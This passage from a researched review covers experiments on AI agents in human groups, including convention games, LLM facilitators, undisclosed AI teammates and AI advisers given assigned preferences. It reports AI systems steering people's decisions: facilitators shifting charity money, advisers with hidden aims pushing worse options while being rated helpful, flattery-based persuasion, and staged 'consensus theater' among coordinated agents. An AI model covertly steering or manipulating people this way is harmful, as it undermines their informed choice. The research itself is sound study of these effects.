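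Abstaining can also make a vote more accurate. Morton and colleagues give the example of three voters who are right 90%, 65% and 65% of the time. Their majority is right about 83% of the time, so the group does better if the two weaker voters abstain and leave the decision to the strongest. If the voters are instead right 83%, 79% and 79% of the time, all three should vote, because their majority is right about 90% of the time. People do not reliably tell these cases apart. Earlier experiments found that less informed voters often abstain, but when nobody knows in advance who is better informed, people typically vote even if they know nothing.

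Finally, people often choose among more than two options. The bulldozer experiment shows that an informed minority can lead a group to one of four sites, but it had only one informed camp. With several camps, copying the most common choice can work against the majority. Suppose five members of the committee want supplier B, four want A, and two want C but prefer A to B. Six of these eleven prefer A to B, yet neutral colleagues who copy the most common choice will support B. Comparing the options two at a time would reveal the majority for A if someone asks C's supporters for their second choice.

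## Experiments with AI agents as equal members of human groups

Agents built on language models can read what others write and adjust their own wording, unlike the bots in Stewart's voting game, which could only display a fixed vote. Several teams have given such agents the same task and incentives as the people in a group. Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how the number of agents changes what a group agrees on.

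### Describing one shape for forty rounds

In the game, 24 members all look at the same tangram, a figure made of seven flat pieces that can resemble an animal, a person or an object. In each of 40 rounds, software pairs the members at random, and both partners describe the figure in one English sentence without seeing each other's. Each then sees the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences are. The score alone determines the pay for the round, from a loss of one yuan to a gain of two, so partners who both describe a sitting rabbit can earn as much as partners who both list triangles.

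The human participants came from Chinese universities and knew that any partner might be an AI, but not how many agents, if any, were playing. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images. They received the rules and an instruction to earn as many points as they could, so they had no particular description to promote.

To measure agreement, the researchers turned each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. With eᵢ as the vector for member i's sentence, the similarity of two sentences is

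sim(i, j) = (eᵢ · eⱼ) / (|eᵢ| |eⱼ|)

The similarity score is 1 for identical sentences and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A group's agreement is the average similarity across all 276 pairs of members in the last round, including pairs of agents.

### Agreement at five agent shares

| Agent share | People | Agents | Agreement | Pairs with one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | 0% |
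| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 | 46% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 | 52% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | 39% |

Agreement was 8.0% higher with three agents than in the all-human group, but 23.1% lower with eight and 14.5% lower with 12. With 18 agents, it exceeded the all-human level again. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number hinders agreement, and a large number restores it on the agents' terms.

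Some of the dip may be arithmetic. Suppose any two people's sentences have a similarity of 0.7, any two agents' 0.8, and a person's and an agent's only 0.5, and that nobody ever adapts to the other side. The group average would be 0.70 with no agents, 0.66 with three, 0.62 with eight or 12, and 0.68 with 18. It falls and recovers because mixed pairs are most common when the numbers of people and agents are close to equal. This arithmetic does not explain the rise observed with three agents.

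The average is also a poor measure of agreement among the people when there are many agents. With 18 agents, 55% of the pairs consist of two agents and only 5% of two people, so 0.725 mostly measures agreement between agents.

### Who moved, and what they ended up writing

To find out whether the people or the agents shifted more, the researchers measured how much closer each member's sentence had moved, by the last round, to the other side's average opening sentence. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people (0.82 against 0.58), but with so few agents the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The people moved further in the groups with eight, 12 and 18 agents, and each of these differences was statistically significant.

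The groups with three and 18 agents agreed about equally strongly, but on very different descriptions. Typical words were "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle" and "asymmetrical" with 18. A language model scored the sentences of the last five rounds from 0 to 1 for how far they likened the figure to something real. The average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18. The score for describing an action was 0.39 with three agents and zero with 18. Two other models scored the same sentences and produced the same pattern.

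Agents wrote three quarters of the sentences in the second group, so the averages would have fallen even if the people's writing had not changed. But if the six people had kept likening the figure to real things at a rate of 0.80, the average would have been at least 0.2, so they must largely have stopped too.

Earlier research on how people refer to things suggests that a compact label for the whole object works better in a long exchange than a list of its parts. The group with 18 agents may therefore have settled on a worse description. People's agreement with the final description also declined as the agent share rose (p = 0.004), so they were using wording they did not much like. This result resembles the apparent unanimity of Pritzlaff-Scheele's committees.

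### The agents' part in the vocabulary

Chen and colleagues write that the eight agents in the one-third group contributed 60.7% of the final words. This is easy to misread, because the score is adjusted for agent share. For each word that lasted to the end, the researchers counted how often agents and people used it in the first three rounds after it appeared. With u for the number of uses and p for the share of members, the agents' score for the word is

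s = (uᴬ/pᴬ) / (uᴬ/pᴬ + uᴴ/pᴴ)

Suppose agents use a new word three times and people use it four times. Agents account for 43% of the uses but are only a third of the group, so the formula gives a score of 9 / (9 + 6), or 60%. A score of 50% means that agents and people contributed equally per head. A score of 60.7% means that agents used the lasting words about one and a half times as much per head as people did while the words were spreading.

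The researchers calculated a similar score for ideas by grouping sentences that described the figure in the same way. Dividing the score for ideas by the score for words gives a ratio that is below 1 when agents influence wording more than content. It was 0.60 in the one-third group, which puts the score for ideas at about 36%, so people there supplied most of the ideas even though agents supplied most of the words. The ratio rose to 1.24 with 12 agents and 1.27 with 18. With 18, the score for ideas reached 100%, which means people had no measurable part in the early spread of any idea that lasted.

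### Why people followed the agents

When the researchers traced whose earlier wording each partner drifted towards, the influence of individual agents and people did not differ significantly at any share of agents. Any extra influence the agents had probably came from their resemblance to each other.

Before any exchange, two agents' sentences were much more alike than two people's, as expected from copies of one model. For a similar reason, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) warns that several AI contributions may add less diversity than their number suggests. The agents' similarity also made them a closely aligned camp, the kind that had the advantage in the 2005 movement model, though nobody had told them to act together.

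The agents' wording was also more stable. In the first 20 rounds, people adopted more of their partners' wording than agents did. Both became more stable later, but people's behaviour changed more. A person who sees nearly the same sentence from one partner after another, and adjusts a little each time, will end up writing something close to it.

People were generally less willing to copy a partner they suspected was an AI. After the game, each person looked at nine of their own exchanges, guessed whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. Suspecting an AI lowered the rating by 0.46 points. Each standard deviation closer to the group's average description raised the rating by 0.23 points, so about two standard deviations of extra closeness offset the suspicion. In the group with 18 agents, however, people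 were more willing to copy partners they took for AIs.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity pressure overcoming resistance, but the evidence for this step is weaker than for the other two. The ratings record what people said afterwards, not what they did in the game. People may also have guessed "AI" because they disliked a description, which would produce the same link between suspicion and reluctance. The statistical model treats each person's nine ratings as independent, so the estimates are probably less precise than reported. The expected increase in conformity pressure with the share of agents was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the reversal is based on six people.

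### Persistent, accommodating and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues tested whether the agents' stability caused their influence by varying the type of agent while keeping the number at eight among 16 people. They told one set of agents to keep their wording as constant as possible and another to imitate their partners. A third set ran on a smaller model from the same family.

| Eight agents among 16 people | Agreement | Ratio of ideas to words |
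|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Accommodating | no significant change | 0.34 |
| Persistent | about 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Persistent agents had more influence over content relative to wording, but they left the group more divided. The movement models have the same trade-off. Agents that accommodated others lost influence over content without significantly changing how much the group agreed.

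The persistent agents were a third of the group, above the 25% at which Centola's confederates overturned a convention, but the group did not unite behind them. One likely reason is that these agents could still make small adjustments, so unlike Centola's confederates, they were not strictly a committed minority. Another likely reason is that people could earn something for partly similar sentences, whereas Centola's players had to match a whole name. A person could therefore borrow one or two of an agent's words and keep the rest of their own sentence without giving in.

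The smaller model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, and people grouped with it converged much as they did with few or no agents. A one-third share of agents is therefore not enough by itself to disrupt a group. Both models are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so the shares at which agents help, disrupt or take over could be quite different for current agents.

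### One session for each share

The participant counts imply that each of the five agent shares was tested in a single group. The 12.5% condition, for example, had 21 people, exactly enough for one group with three agents. In a game like this, a few chance exchanges early on can affect which description spreads and how far, so a second all-human group might have scored well above or below 0.695. The small p-values reported for agreement do not rule out such chance differences between groups, because with one session per condition they can only reflect variation within sessions.

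The trials with persistent and accommodating agents partly repeat the first trial with eight agents. Both groups also had eight standard-model agents, and neither agreed much better than the first group. The drop at a one-third share is therefore better supported than the rise at 12.5% or the recovery at 75%, each of which rests on one group. The rise at 12.5%, though among the least certain results, would be the most relevant to a committee considering whether to admit one or two agents.

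The experiment also had no all-AI group of 24. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) recommends comparing human-only, AI-only and mixed groups under matched conditions. An AI-only group could show whether the agents would have settled on the same triangles without the six people in the 75% condition.

The setting also limits the findings. Every group described the same tangram, and people writing in a second language may have been more likely than native speakers to borrow an agent's fluent phrasing. Nobody had a reason to care which description won, and nobody could argue for one, as AI teammates in open discussion can. The agents did not try to steer anyone, so the result is more relevant to accidental influence than to manipulation. It suggests that a group's wording and ideas can shift even when every agent is only trying to match its partner.

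### When members gain by differing

A traffic game has the repetition that the tangram game lacks. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 20 choose between two roads every round. A road used by n of the N members takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so the group's total travel time is lowest when it splits evenly. The researchers ran 12 all-human groups and 24 mixed groups with 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents, and registered the main analysis in advance.

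The all-human groups stayed close to an even split between the two roads. In the mixed groups, the split became more uneven as the share of agents rose, because the agents tended to crowd onto the same road. People increasingly took the other one. With 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. If all the agents had taken one road and all the people the other, the averages would have been 80 and 40 minutes, so the agents and people had separated almost completely.

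In both games, agents that resembled one another made similar choices, but people responded in opposite ways. The tangram game rewards people for matching the others, which makes a cluster of similar agents worth joining, while the traffic game rewards them for avoiding the crowd. A group seeking consensus is like the tangram game, because its members must reach the same decision. The results from Ezaki and colleagues therefore strengthen the evidence that the share of agents in a group affects its behavior, but they do not confirm the particular shares at which Chen's groups agreed or fell apart.

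Adding agents that are similar to one another doesn't necessarily narrow what people contribute. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and Gemini 2.5 agents made guesses to search for high-value solutions. Mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only agents, and people made more unique guesses when agents were present. Unlike forming a convention, which rewards agreement, a search rewards members for trying different things.

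Agent share may be the wrong quantity to watch. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* (2021) describes two arrangements of 15 people and 15 bots, with a different mix of people and bots within each subgroup. One arrangement performed significantly worse, apparently because its bots interacted more with each other.

### A few slightly random bots

Machines that don't use language can change how people behave towards each other. Shirado and Christakis (2017), in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, recruited 4,000 people for a colouring game. Each session had a network of 20 positions. Each player chose green, orange or purple and could see only the colours of the players they were linked to. The group won if, within five minutes, no two linked players had the same colour.

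Groups often got stuck in this game because everyone behaved sensibly. A player who has picked the least common colour among their neighbours cannot reduce their own clashes by switching, but they may still clash with a neighbour, and fixing this may require someone elsewhere to make a choice that looks wrong. Three of the 20 players were bots. A bot normally switched to the least common colour among its neighbours, but in some conditions it picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time.

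Three bots that acted at random 10% of the time, placed in the best-connected positions, cut the median time to a solution from 232.4 seconds to 103.1. Groups with these bots solved 17 of 20 games, compared with 20 of 30 for people alone. People near the centre of the network became more willing to try an apparently wrong colour, while people at the edge became less willing. Clashes between players with no link to a bot also cleared up sooner. Bots with no randomness left people stuck for longer, and bots that acted at random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network.

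This was the only one of nine combinations of randomness and position that differed significantly from the all-human groups (P = 0.015). Nine independent tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in eight. However, a joint test across all the conditions was also significant (P = 0.024). The explanation also fits the all-human groups, which solved more games when well-connected players occasionally made odd choices.

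In another 20 sessions, Shirado and Christakis told the players which positions the bots held. This made no detectable difference to solution times (P = 0.435). Disclosure might have more effect in a discussion, because players in the colouring game only have to react to a colour, not adopt anyone's wording or accept anyone's view. In Chen's game, people were less willing to copy a partner they took for an AI.

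Linked players in this game have to differ, so it is not a consensus problem, but it is good evidence that 15% of a group can influence all of it from the right positions. Chen's random pairing rules out such positions by giving every member the same chance of meeting every other. In Shirado and Christakis (2020), *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots intervened in people's choice of partners in a game where players could contribute to a common good. Cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the course of the game. Like the lopsided networks in Stewart's voting game, these bots worked by changing who dealt with whom.

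### One person among three agents

None of these games involves arguing for an opinion. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) placed one person at a time in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents that argued for opinions. The 127 participants lived in Britain and the United States.

Each person gave an opinion on a statement, on a scale from −50 to +50, and then updated it after each of four rounds of messages. One statement concerned a fact, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other concerned values, such as whether customers must always leave a tip. For 41 people, all three agents argued against the person's first opinion. For 43, one agent opposed it and two supported it throughout. For the other 43, one agent opposed it at first, a second joined in round three, and the third joined in round four.

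On questions of value, the arrangement of the agents made almost no difference, and only about one person in ten ever changed sides. People's opinions shifted much more on questions of fact. The first two columns of figures in the table are averages over the four rounds, in points on the 100-point scale, calculated from the coefficients of Lee and Lee's statistical model.

| Agents' views on a question of fact | Movement in either direction | Net movement away from first opinion | Changed sides at least once |
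|---|---|---|---|
| All three opposed | 31 | 12 | 46% |
| One opposed, two in support | 24 | 13 | 26% |
| Opposition spread from one to three | 18 | 3 | 37% |

People's opinions moved most when the agents formed a united majority, and this effect was statistically reliable. But much of the movement cancelled out, because some people moved towards the agents' view while others became surer of their first opinion. Neither the net movement nor the share of people who changed sides differed reliably between the three arrangements. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a united majority of agents affects people's opinions, but much weaker evidence that it persuades people to agree with the agents.

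The net figures are also very noisy. After the first round, people in the second and third arrangements had received the same treatment, with one agent opposed and two in support, but the model's estimates of their average net movement are about 12 points and one point, respectively. A gap that large between identically treated groups has to come from chance or from differences in who was in them.

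Two features of the design make even the overall shift in opinion hard to interpret. The agents opposed whatever the person had said, so when someone began with a false belief, the agents were correcting it, and a change of mind was an improvement. The study also had no condition without agents, and people may change their answers on their own when asked the same question five times. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, did compare several agents with a single agent, and found that people changed their opinions more and felt more pressure when several agents addressed them.

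The participants' written comments help explain why some resisted. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee report that people who found the agents repetitive or unresponsive often suspected coordinated pressure and kept their first view. Some dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and saw the lone dissenter as more independent. When agents changed sides, some people became more confident in the new view, while others suspected that somebody had arranged the change.

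Lee and Lee warn of "consensus theater", in which an operator stages agreement among coordinated agents to push people towards a choice. Their participants knew that they were talking to AI agents, and many realised that the agreement was staged. Undisclosed agents that varied their wording would arouse less suspicion. The participants also had no human allies in the chat, whereas a committee member who doubts three agents can turn to a colleague.

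### Set against the fish experiment

In the golden shiner trials, Couzin and colleagues kept two opposed camps fixed and varied the number of untrained fish. None of the experiments with AI agents used this design.

| | Couzin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Lee and Lee | Shirado and Christakis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 11, 16 or 21 fish | 24 members, 0 to 18 of them agents | one person, three agents | 17 people, three bots |
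| What varied | number of untrained fish | number, persistence and model of the agents | how the agents' views lined up | the bots' randomness and position |
| Opposed camps | six against five | none by design | agents for and against the person's view | none |
| Neutral members | 0, 5 or 10 | not varied | none | not applicable |
| Means of influence | movement | written descriptions | written arguments | choice of colour |
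| Result measured | which of two targets the school reached | similarity of wording | one person's opinion | time to a valid colouring |
| Repeats | 18 trials per condition | one session per condition | 41 to 43 people per condition | 20 or 30 sessions per condition |

Chen and colleagues kept the group at 24 and replaced people with agents, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of eight extra agents from the effect of eight missing people. Couzin's team added untrained fish without removing any trained ones. A real committee that admits an agent usually keeps all its human members, which is closer to the design of the fish experiment.

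Preference strength is the variable the experiments match best, since Chen's persistent agents held to their wording much as the yellow-trained fish held to their target. Agents are better subjects than fish for studying preference strength, because a researcher could raise their persistence in small steps until the group either followed or split.

The outcome is harder to compare. A school of fish that reaches the blue target has clearly followed the fish that favored blue. But similarity between sentences is a matter of degree, and a group's average similarity does not show whose view prevailed, so Chen's team needed separate measures of movement, words and ideas. The groups in Lee and Lee's chats never make a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether a shift in one person's opinion would have changed one.

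These experiments did not test the role of neutral members. The people in the 12.5% group were not divided into a majority and a determined minority, so the three agents had no majority control to restore. The agents did resemble uninformed members in that they had no goal of their own, tended to adapt to the people around them, and were present when agreement rose. But they were less neutral than their instructions, because copies of one model began with nearly the same description of the figure, whereas untrained fish have no reason to share a leaning beyond the preferences of their species. If a committee invited several such agents as neutral members, they might side with the majority, as the fish did, or form a third camp.

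## Experiments with AI teammates, facilitators and advisers

The agents in the tangram game could describe a shape but not argue for their description. In other experiments, language models moderated conversations about charities, ethical dilemmas and policy, joined them as members or advised people privately. Some of these experiments recorded a decision the AI could have changed, while others measured only how the conversation went.

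### Drafting a statement the group can accept

In the best-known early experiment on AI mediation, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked people to write down their opinions on social and political questions instead of discussing them live. A language model drafted statements meant to express each group's shared views, and revised them after members criticised them. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and a 2025 paper by Claggett, Kraut and Shirado as linking AI mediation to greater consensus and perceived fairness.

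A model that drafts the group's statement has a lot of control over its wording, but here the members could object in writing before it became final. People who receive an AI recap after a meeting may never read it closely enough to object. Agreeing on a statement is also easier than agreeing on a choice. The supplier committee could unanimously endorse a paragraph saying that price and reliability both matter and still split six to five over whom to hire.

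### Dividing charity money in five minutes

Later models were fast enough to moderate a conversation as it happened. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide $7,200 of real money among nine charities. In each of three rounds, group members privately divided a budget among a different three of the charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. The final splits determined the donations, and groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the money went.

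In the first experiment, 68 groups tried Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators, all with the same short instruction to help the group agree. In the second, 225 groups tried two versions of the Gemini facilitator and held one discussion without a facilitator. One version mainly summarised, while the other looked for problems, such as members agreeing without giving reasons, and usually responded with questions. Every group went through all three conditions of its experiment in random order.

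The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement within a group (Dₒ) with the disagreement expected if the same numbers were shuffled at random (Dₑ):

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

On the rescaled agreement measure, identical splits score 100 and chance-level agreement scores 25. If two members divide the money 50–30–20 and the third divides it 40–40–20, the group scores about 89.

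Facilitation did not significantly raise agreement in either experiment. But there was almost no room for improvement, because the median score after discussion was already 100, meaning that in at least half the groups, all members chose the same split. Strangers who can divide a sum any way they like, and who gain influence by agreeing, will usually find a compromise. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a facilitator would help a committee stuck between two suppliers.

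### Some of the money moved anyway

The facilitators did change what some groups decided. The Global Fund for Women's share of a round's budget was 5.5 percentage points lower when the facilitator asked questions, and 3.8 points lower when it summarised, than in discussions without a facilitator. For a charity that would otherwise get a third of the money, losing 5.5 points cuts its share by about a sixth.

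Parisi and colleagues describe their analysis of individual charities as exploratory, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the two differences, which both had p-values below 0.001. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, there were 18 comparisons, and even one result that strong would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

That calculation assumes that the observations are independent, but those from three people who have just agreed on a split are not. Each charity came up once per group, so about 75 groups discussed it under each condition. If the analysis counted the three members of a group separately, allowing for their agreement would raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. The evidence for steering is good enough to take seriously, but researchers need to repeat the experiment and name the charities beforehand.

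The researchers concluded from the transcripts that the facilitators steered groups by repeating people's suggestions. When one member proposed an unusual split, the facilitator often restated it, which made it look more official and gave the others a number to start from. The shifts tended to be larger for charities where people's own allocations varied more, as this explanation predicts.

It is less clear why the same charity lost money under both facilitators. If a facilitator repeats any unusual proposal, some should favour the charity and others count against it, so the effects should mostly cancel out over 75 groups. A consistent loss suggests either that most of the unusual proposals went against this charity or that the model was biased against it. Either way, the steering was unintended, since nobody had instructed the facilitator to favour any charity.

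The first experiment provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups without a facilitator did. But every discussion in the first experiment had a facilitator, so the comparison groups must have come from the second experiment, which had different participants.

### Who does the talking

A facilitator has no vote, but it can take up much of the conversation. The table gives averages per five-minute discussion. The last column is calculated from the word counts that Parisi and colleagues report.

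| Facilitator | Messages from the three people | Messages from the AI | AI's share of all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 0 | 0% |
| Gemini, asking questions | 14.0 | 3.9 | 48% |
| Gemini, summarising | 14.0 | 4.3 | 59% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, short instruction | 12.4 | 2.0 | 65% |
| Gemini, short instruction | 10.3 | 6.1 | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, short instruction | 10.9 | 5.1 | 85% |

In the second experiment, people sent only about one message fewer when a facilitator was present. In the first, they sent fewer messages with the two wordier models than with Claude 4.5 Haiku. GPT-5 mini wrote almost 580 words per discussion. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, reading them all would take nearly half of the five-minute discussion. Many people presumably skimmed, so a model's share of the words doesn't measure its influence.

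People liked having a facilitator, and they preferred the wordier models to Claude 4.5 Haiku. Many said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but messages were no more evenly spread among the three members than without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, because a person can feel heard when someone acknowledges their point, even if they speak no more than before. Still, participants reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitators shifted money. An organisation that judged its meeting assistant by a satisfaction survey would not notice the steering.

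People who cared more about the outcome were also less likely to prefer having no facilitator (r = −0.32). Those who preferred having none often said their group already agreed, as most groups did. A committee with a real conflict might welcome a facilitator more than these groups did, and so give it more opportunity to influence the result.

An AI member can dominate a conversation too. Nixon and colleagues (2026) studied 33 groups, 16 of which included an AI peer. The AI talked the most and added the least new information. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier research in which people found an AI agent in group chats helpful but disliked it when it dominated the discussion.

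### Teammates that people took for human

Yan and colleagues tested whether an undisclosed AI teammate's manner affects a group. They placed 905 people in groups of three for a ten-minute text discussion. Some groups were all human, and others had one or two AI members. Everyone appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and the researchers revealed only afterwards that some teammates were AIs.

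The groups ranked items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the cold, discussed an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, or worked on creative writing. The researchers instructed some AI members to be supportive, by encouraging others and building agreement, and some to be contrarian, by questioning and dissenting.

People had limited ability to tell which teammates were AI. Contrarian agents lowered both the quality of discussion and psychological safety, which is members' sense that they can speak up without being embarrassed or punished. Supportive agents improved the quality of discussion and left psychological safety unchanged. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for differences in how well people detected the AI, so the agents could affect people who recognized them as AI.

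Each person did the task alone before and after the discussion. The groups never had to make a decision, so the experiment did not test whether AI teammates change one. But lower psychological safety could affect a group that adopts proposals when nobody objects. If an aggressive teammate makes two people reluctant to speak, the chair may take their silence for agreement.

The experiment may also understate this effect, because Yan and colleagues excluded 67 people who had sent fewer than five messages and kept them very short. Some may have been inattentive, but a contrarian agent may have silenced others.

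Dissent from an AI can also help a group. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI playing devil's advocate challenged the majority's view, which reduced groupthink and improved the group's decisions. Having a recognised role may have made its dissent seem less unpleasant than that of Kevin, the contrarian. This could explain the different results, although the two experiments also used different tasks and measures.

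The supportive manner may be more useful to a minority trying to steer a group. An agent that praises everyone's contributions and then summarises them in favour of supplier B would probably meet less resistance than one that attacks supplier A. Yan's experiment did not test this, because its supportive agents had no option to promote, but it does show that people can find an agent pleasant to work with without recognising it as an AI.

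### At the table or in a side room

People who know that a participant is an AI still have to decide how much attention to give it. Johnson and colleagues studied this with 18 pairs of people, who held spoken discussions on video calls with an AI agent. The agent could speak without being asked, and the researchers had designed it to be subtly persuasive. Each pair tried three arrangements:

- At the roundtable, the agent sat with the pair on screen and could speak at any time.
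- In the peripheral arrangement, it sat outside the table and spoke only when someone invited it.
- In the breakout arrangement, it was absent from the shared call, and either person could leave to consult it in a private room.

When the agent was in the shared space, the pairs cooperated more and examined its contributions more critically. But they also felt they had to respond to it out of politeness, which gave it more chances to influence the discussion.

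In the breakout arrangement, each person decided which of the agent's ideas to bring back to the other person. This filtered out some of the agent's influence, but people also became more competitive and used the agent to strengthen their own case. They did not notice that it was persuading them, because it did so by telling them they were right.

The study cannot show how often the agent changed a decision. With 18 pairs, it is better suited to showing how people handle an agent than to measuring its effect. A pair also has no majority for the agent to join or oppose. The arrangements that made the agent more prominent also gave people less control over it, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of prominence and control. An agent that is present in the discussion but speaks only when invited might keep the critical scrutiny without the pressure to respond.

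The findings suggest why removing an agent from a meeting might not remove its influence. If the agent makes a weak argument in the meeting, two people can scrutinize it, but if it advises one of them privately, it has to convince only that person, who then presents the argument as their own.

### An adviser with a randomly assigned preference

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter. The trial behind it, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), tested this assumption. The researchers gave a set of farm data and an AI coding agent to 50 analysts who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with working out what caused what. The analysts had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members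 of a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommend expanding or ending it.

Four choices along the way had two defensible answers each. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | yield per unit of operating cost | yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | adjust for differences in their levels | compare their changes over time |
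| Which farms to assess | all members | only those enrolled in the programme |
| How to weight them | by production | each farm equally |

For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the analyst's agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The analysts did not know that their agent had an assigned preference. The agent had to argue honestly, leave the data unaltered and abandon its preference if the evidence clearly went against it.

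On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the agents' influence was equally strong in both directions, 86% of analysts chose a given option when the agent favoured it and 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. That 72-percentage-point difference matches the effect Herdağdelen and colleagues report.

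Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake, and it may often have been a sign of indifference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In those decisions, the analysts were much like uninformed group members who hear from only one informed camp.

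Analysts who did take a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The trial did not compare the agent with a human colleague who argued the same case first, so it does not show that AI is unusually persuasive. KIberblick points out that the first proposal in any meeting tends to anchor the discussion.

### How small choices settle a recommendation

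The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller and less certain direct effect. It raised the chance of a given recommendation by 17 percentage points (p = 0.069), with a plausible range, inferred from the p-value, of about −1 to +35 points.

The four earlier choices may have had more influence on the recommendation. The agent's assigned preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. If the programme raises yields by getting farmers to spend more on fertiliser, for example, it looks good per hectare but poor per unit of cost, so the analyst's choice of measure strongly influences the recommendation.

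This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the 82% figure needs confirming. Four coin flips have 16 possible combinations, which leaves only about three analysts for each. But the mechanism is familiar from committees. If the supplier committee accepts an AI's suggestion to compare bids on unit price, it may have already chosen the cheaper supplier before anyone mentions either one.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of this influence. Most remembered their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have found those arguments convincing, or borrowed them to justify a choice they had not thought much about. Either way, a reader could not have told from the explanations how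 much the agent had contributed.

Several features of the trial probably raised the 86% figure. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. The trial used one task, one model and invented data. The rate could be much lower for a director with 20 years in an industry, though 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference among the analysts. With 50 people, however, only a large difference would have shown up.

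In the same report, only 6% of the analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The 55% figure probably comes from very few people. *Everything but the Software* (2026) notes that the trial recruited 61 analysts and that 50 used the agent. If the other 11 were the comparison group, 55% is six people. Even so, the gap is large, and a committee that banned such agents to protect its independence might get worse analysis.

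The agent in this trial was honest and argued only for reasonable options. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, some AI advisers secretly promoted options that the researchers had designed to be worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated their options before and after consulting an adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. The advisers with hidden aims moved preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones.

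At least three quarters of participants still called these advisers helpful. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% said so of the neutral adviser, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two hidden persuaders. People may have sensed some difference, but it was far too small to warn them.

### When several members ask the same model

Herdağdelen and colleagues tested analysts one at a time, and the coin flips gave different analysts different advice. Members of a committee who all consult the same model are likely to get similar advice. The trial did not include committees, so any conclusion about how similar advice would affect their decision is an inference.

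A model can be very consistent when nobody assigns it a preference. KIberblick reports that the agent picked the same five options in 91% of such runs. If it had chosen each option by flipping a coin, any particular combination would have come up in about 3% of runs. If eleven analysts followed that shared default as often as the people in the trial followed their assigned default, nine or ten of them would choose the same option.

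Whether this harms the decision depends on how good the adviser is and how many members follow it. We can see this in the earlier committee of eleven, whose members are each right 60% of the time, by letting only some of them adopt the shared adviser's answer before the vote.

| Members who adopt the adviser's answer | Committee is right if the adviser is right 60% of the time | Committee is right if the adviser is right 80% of the time |
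|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 70% | 82% |
| 5 | 62% | 81% |
| 11 | 60% | 80% |

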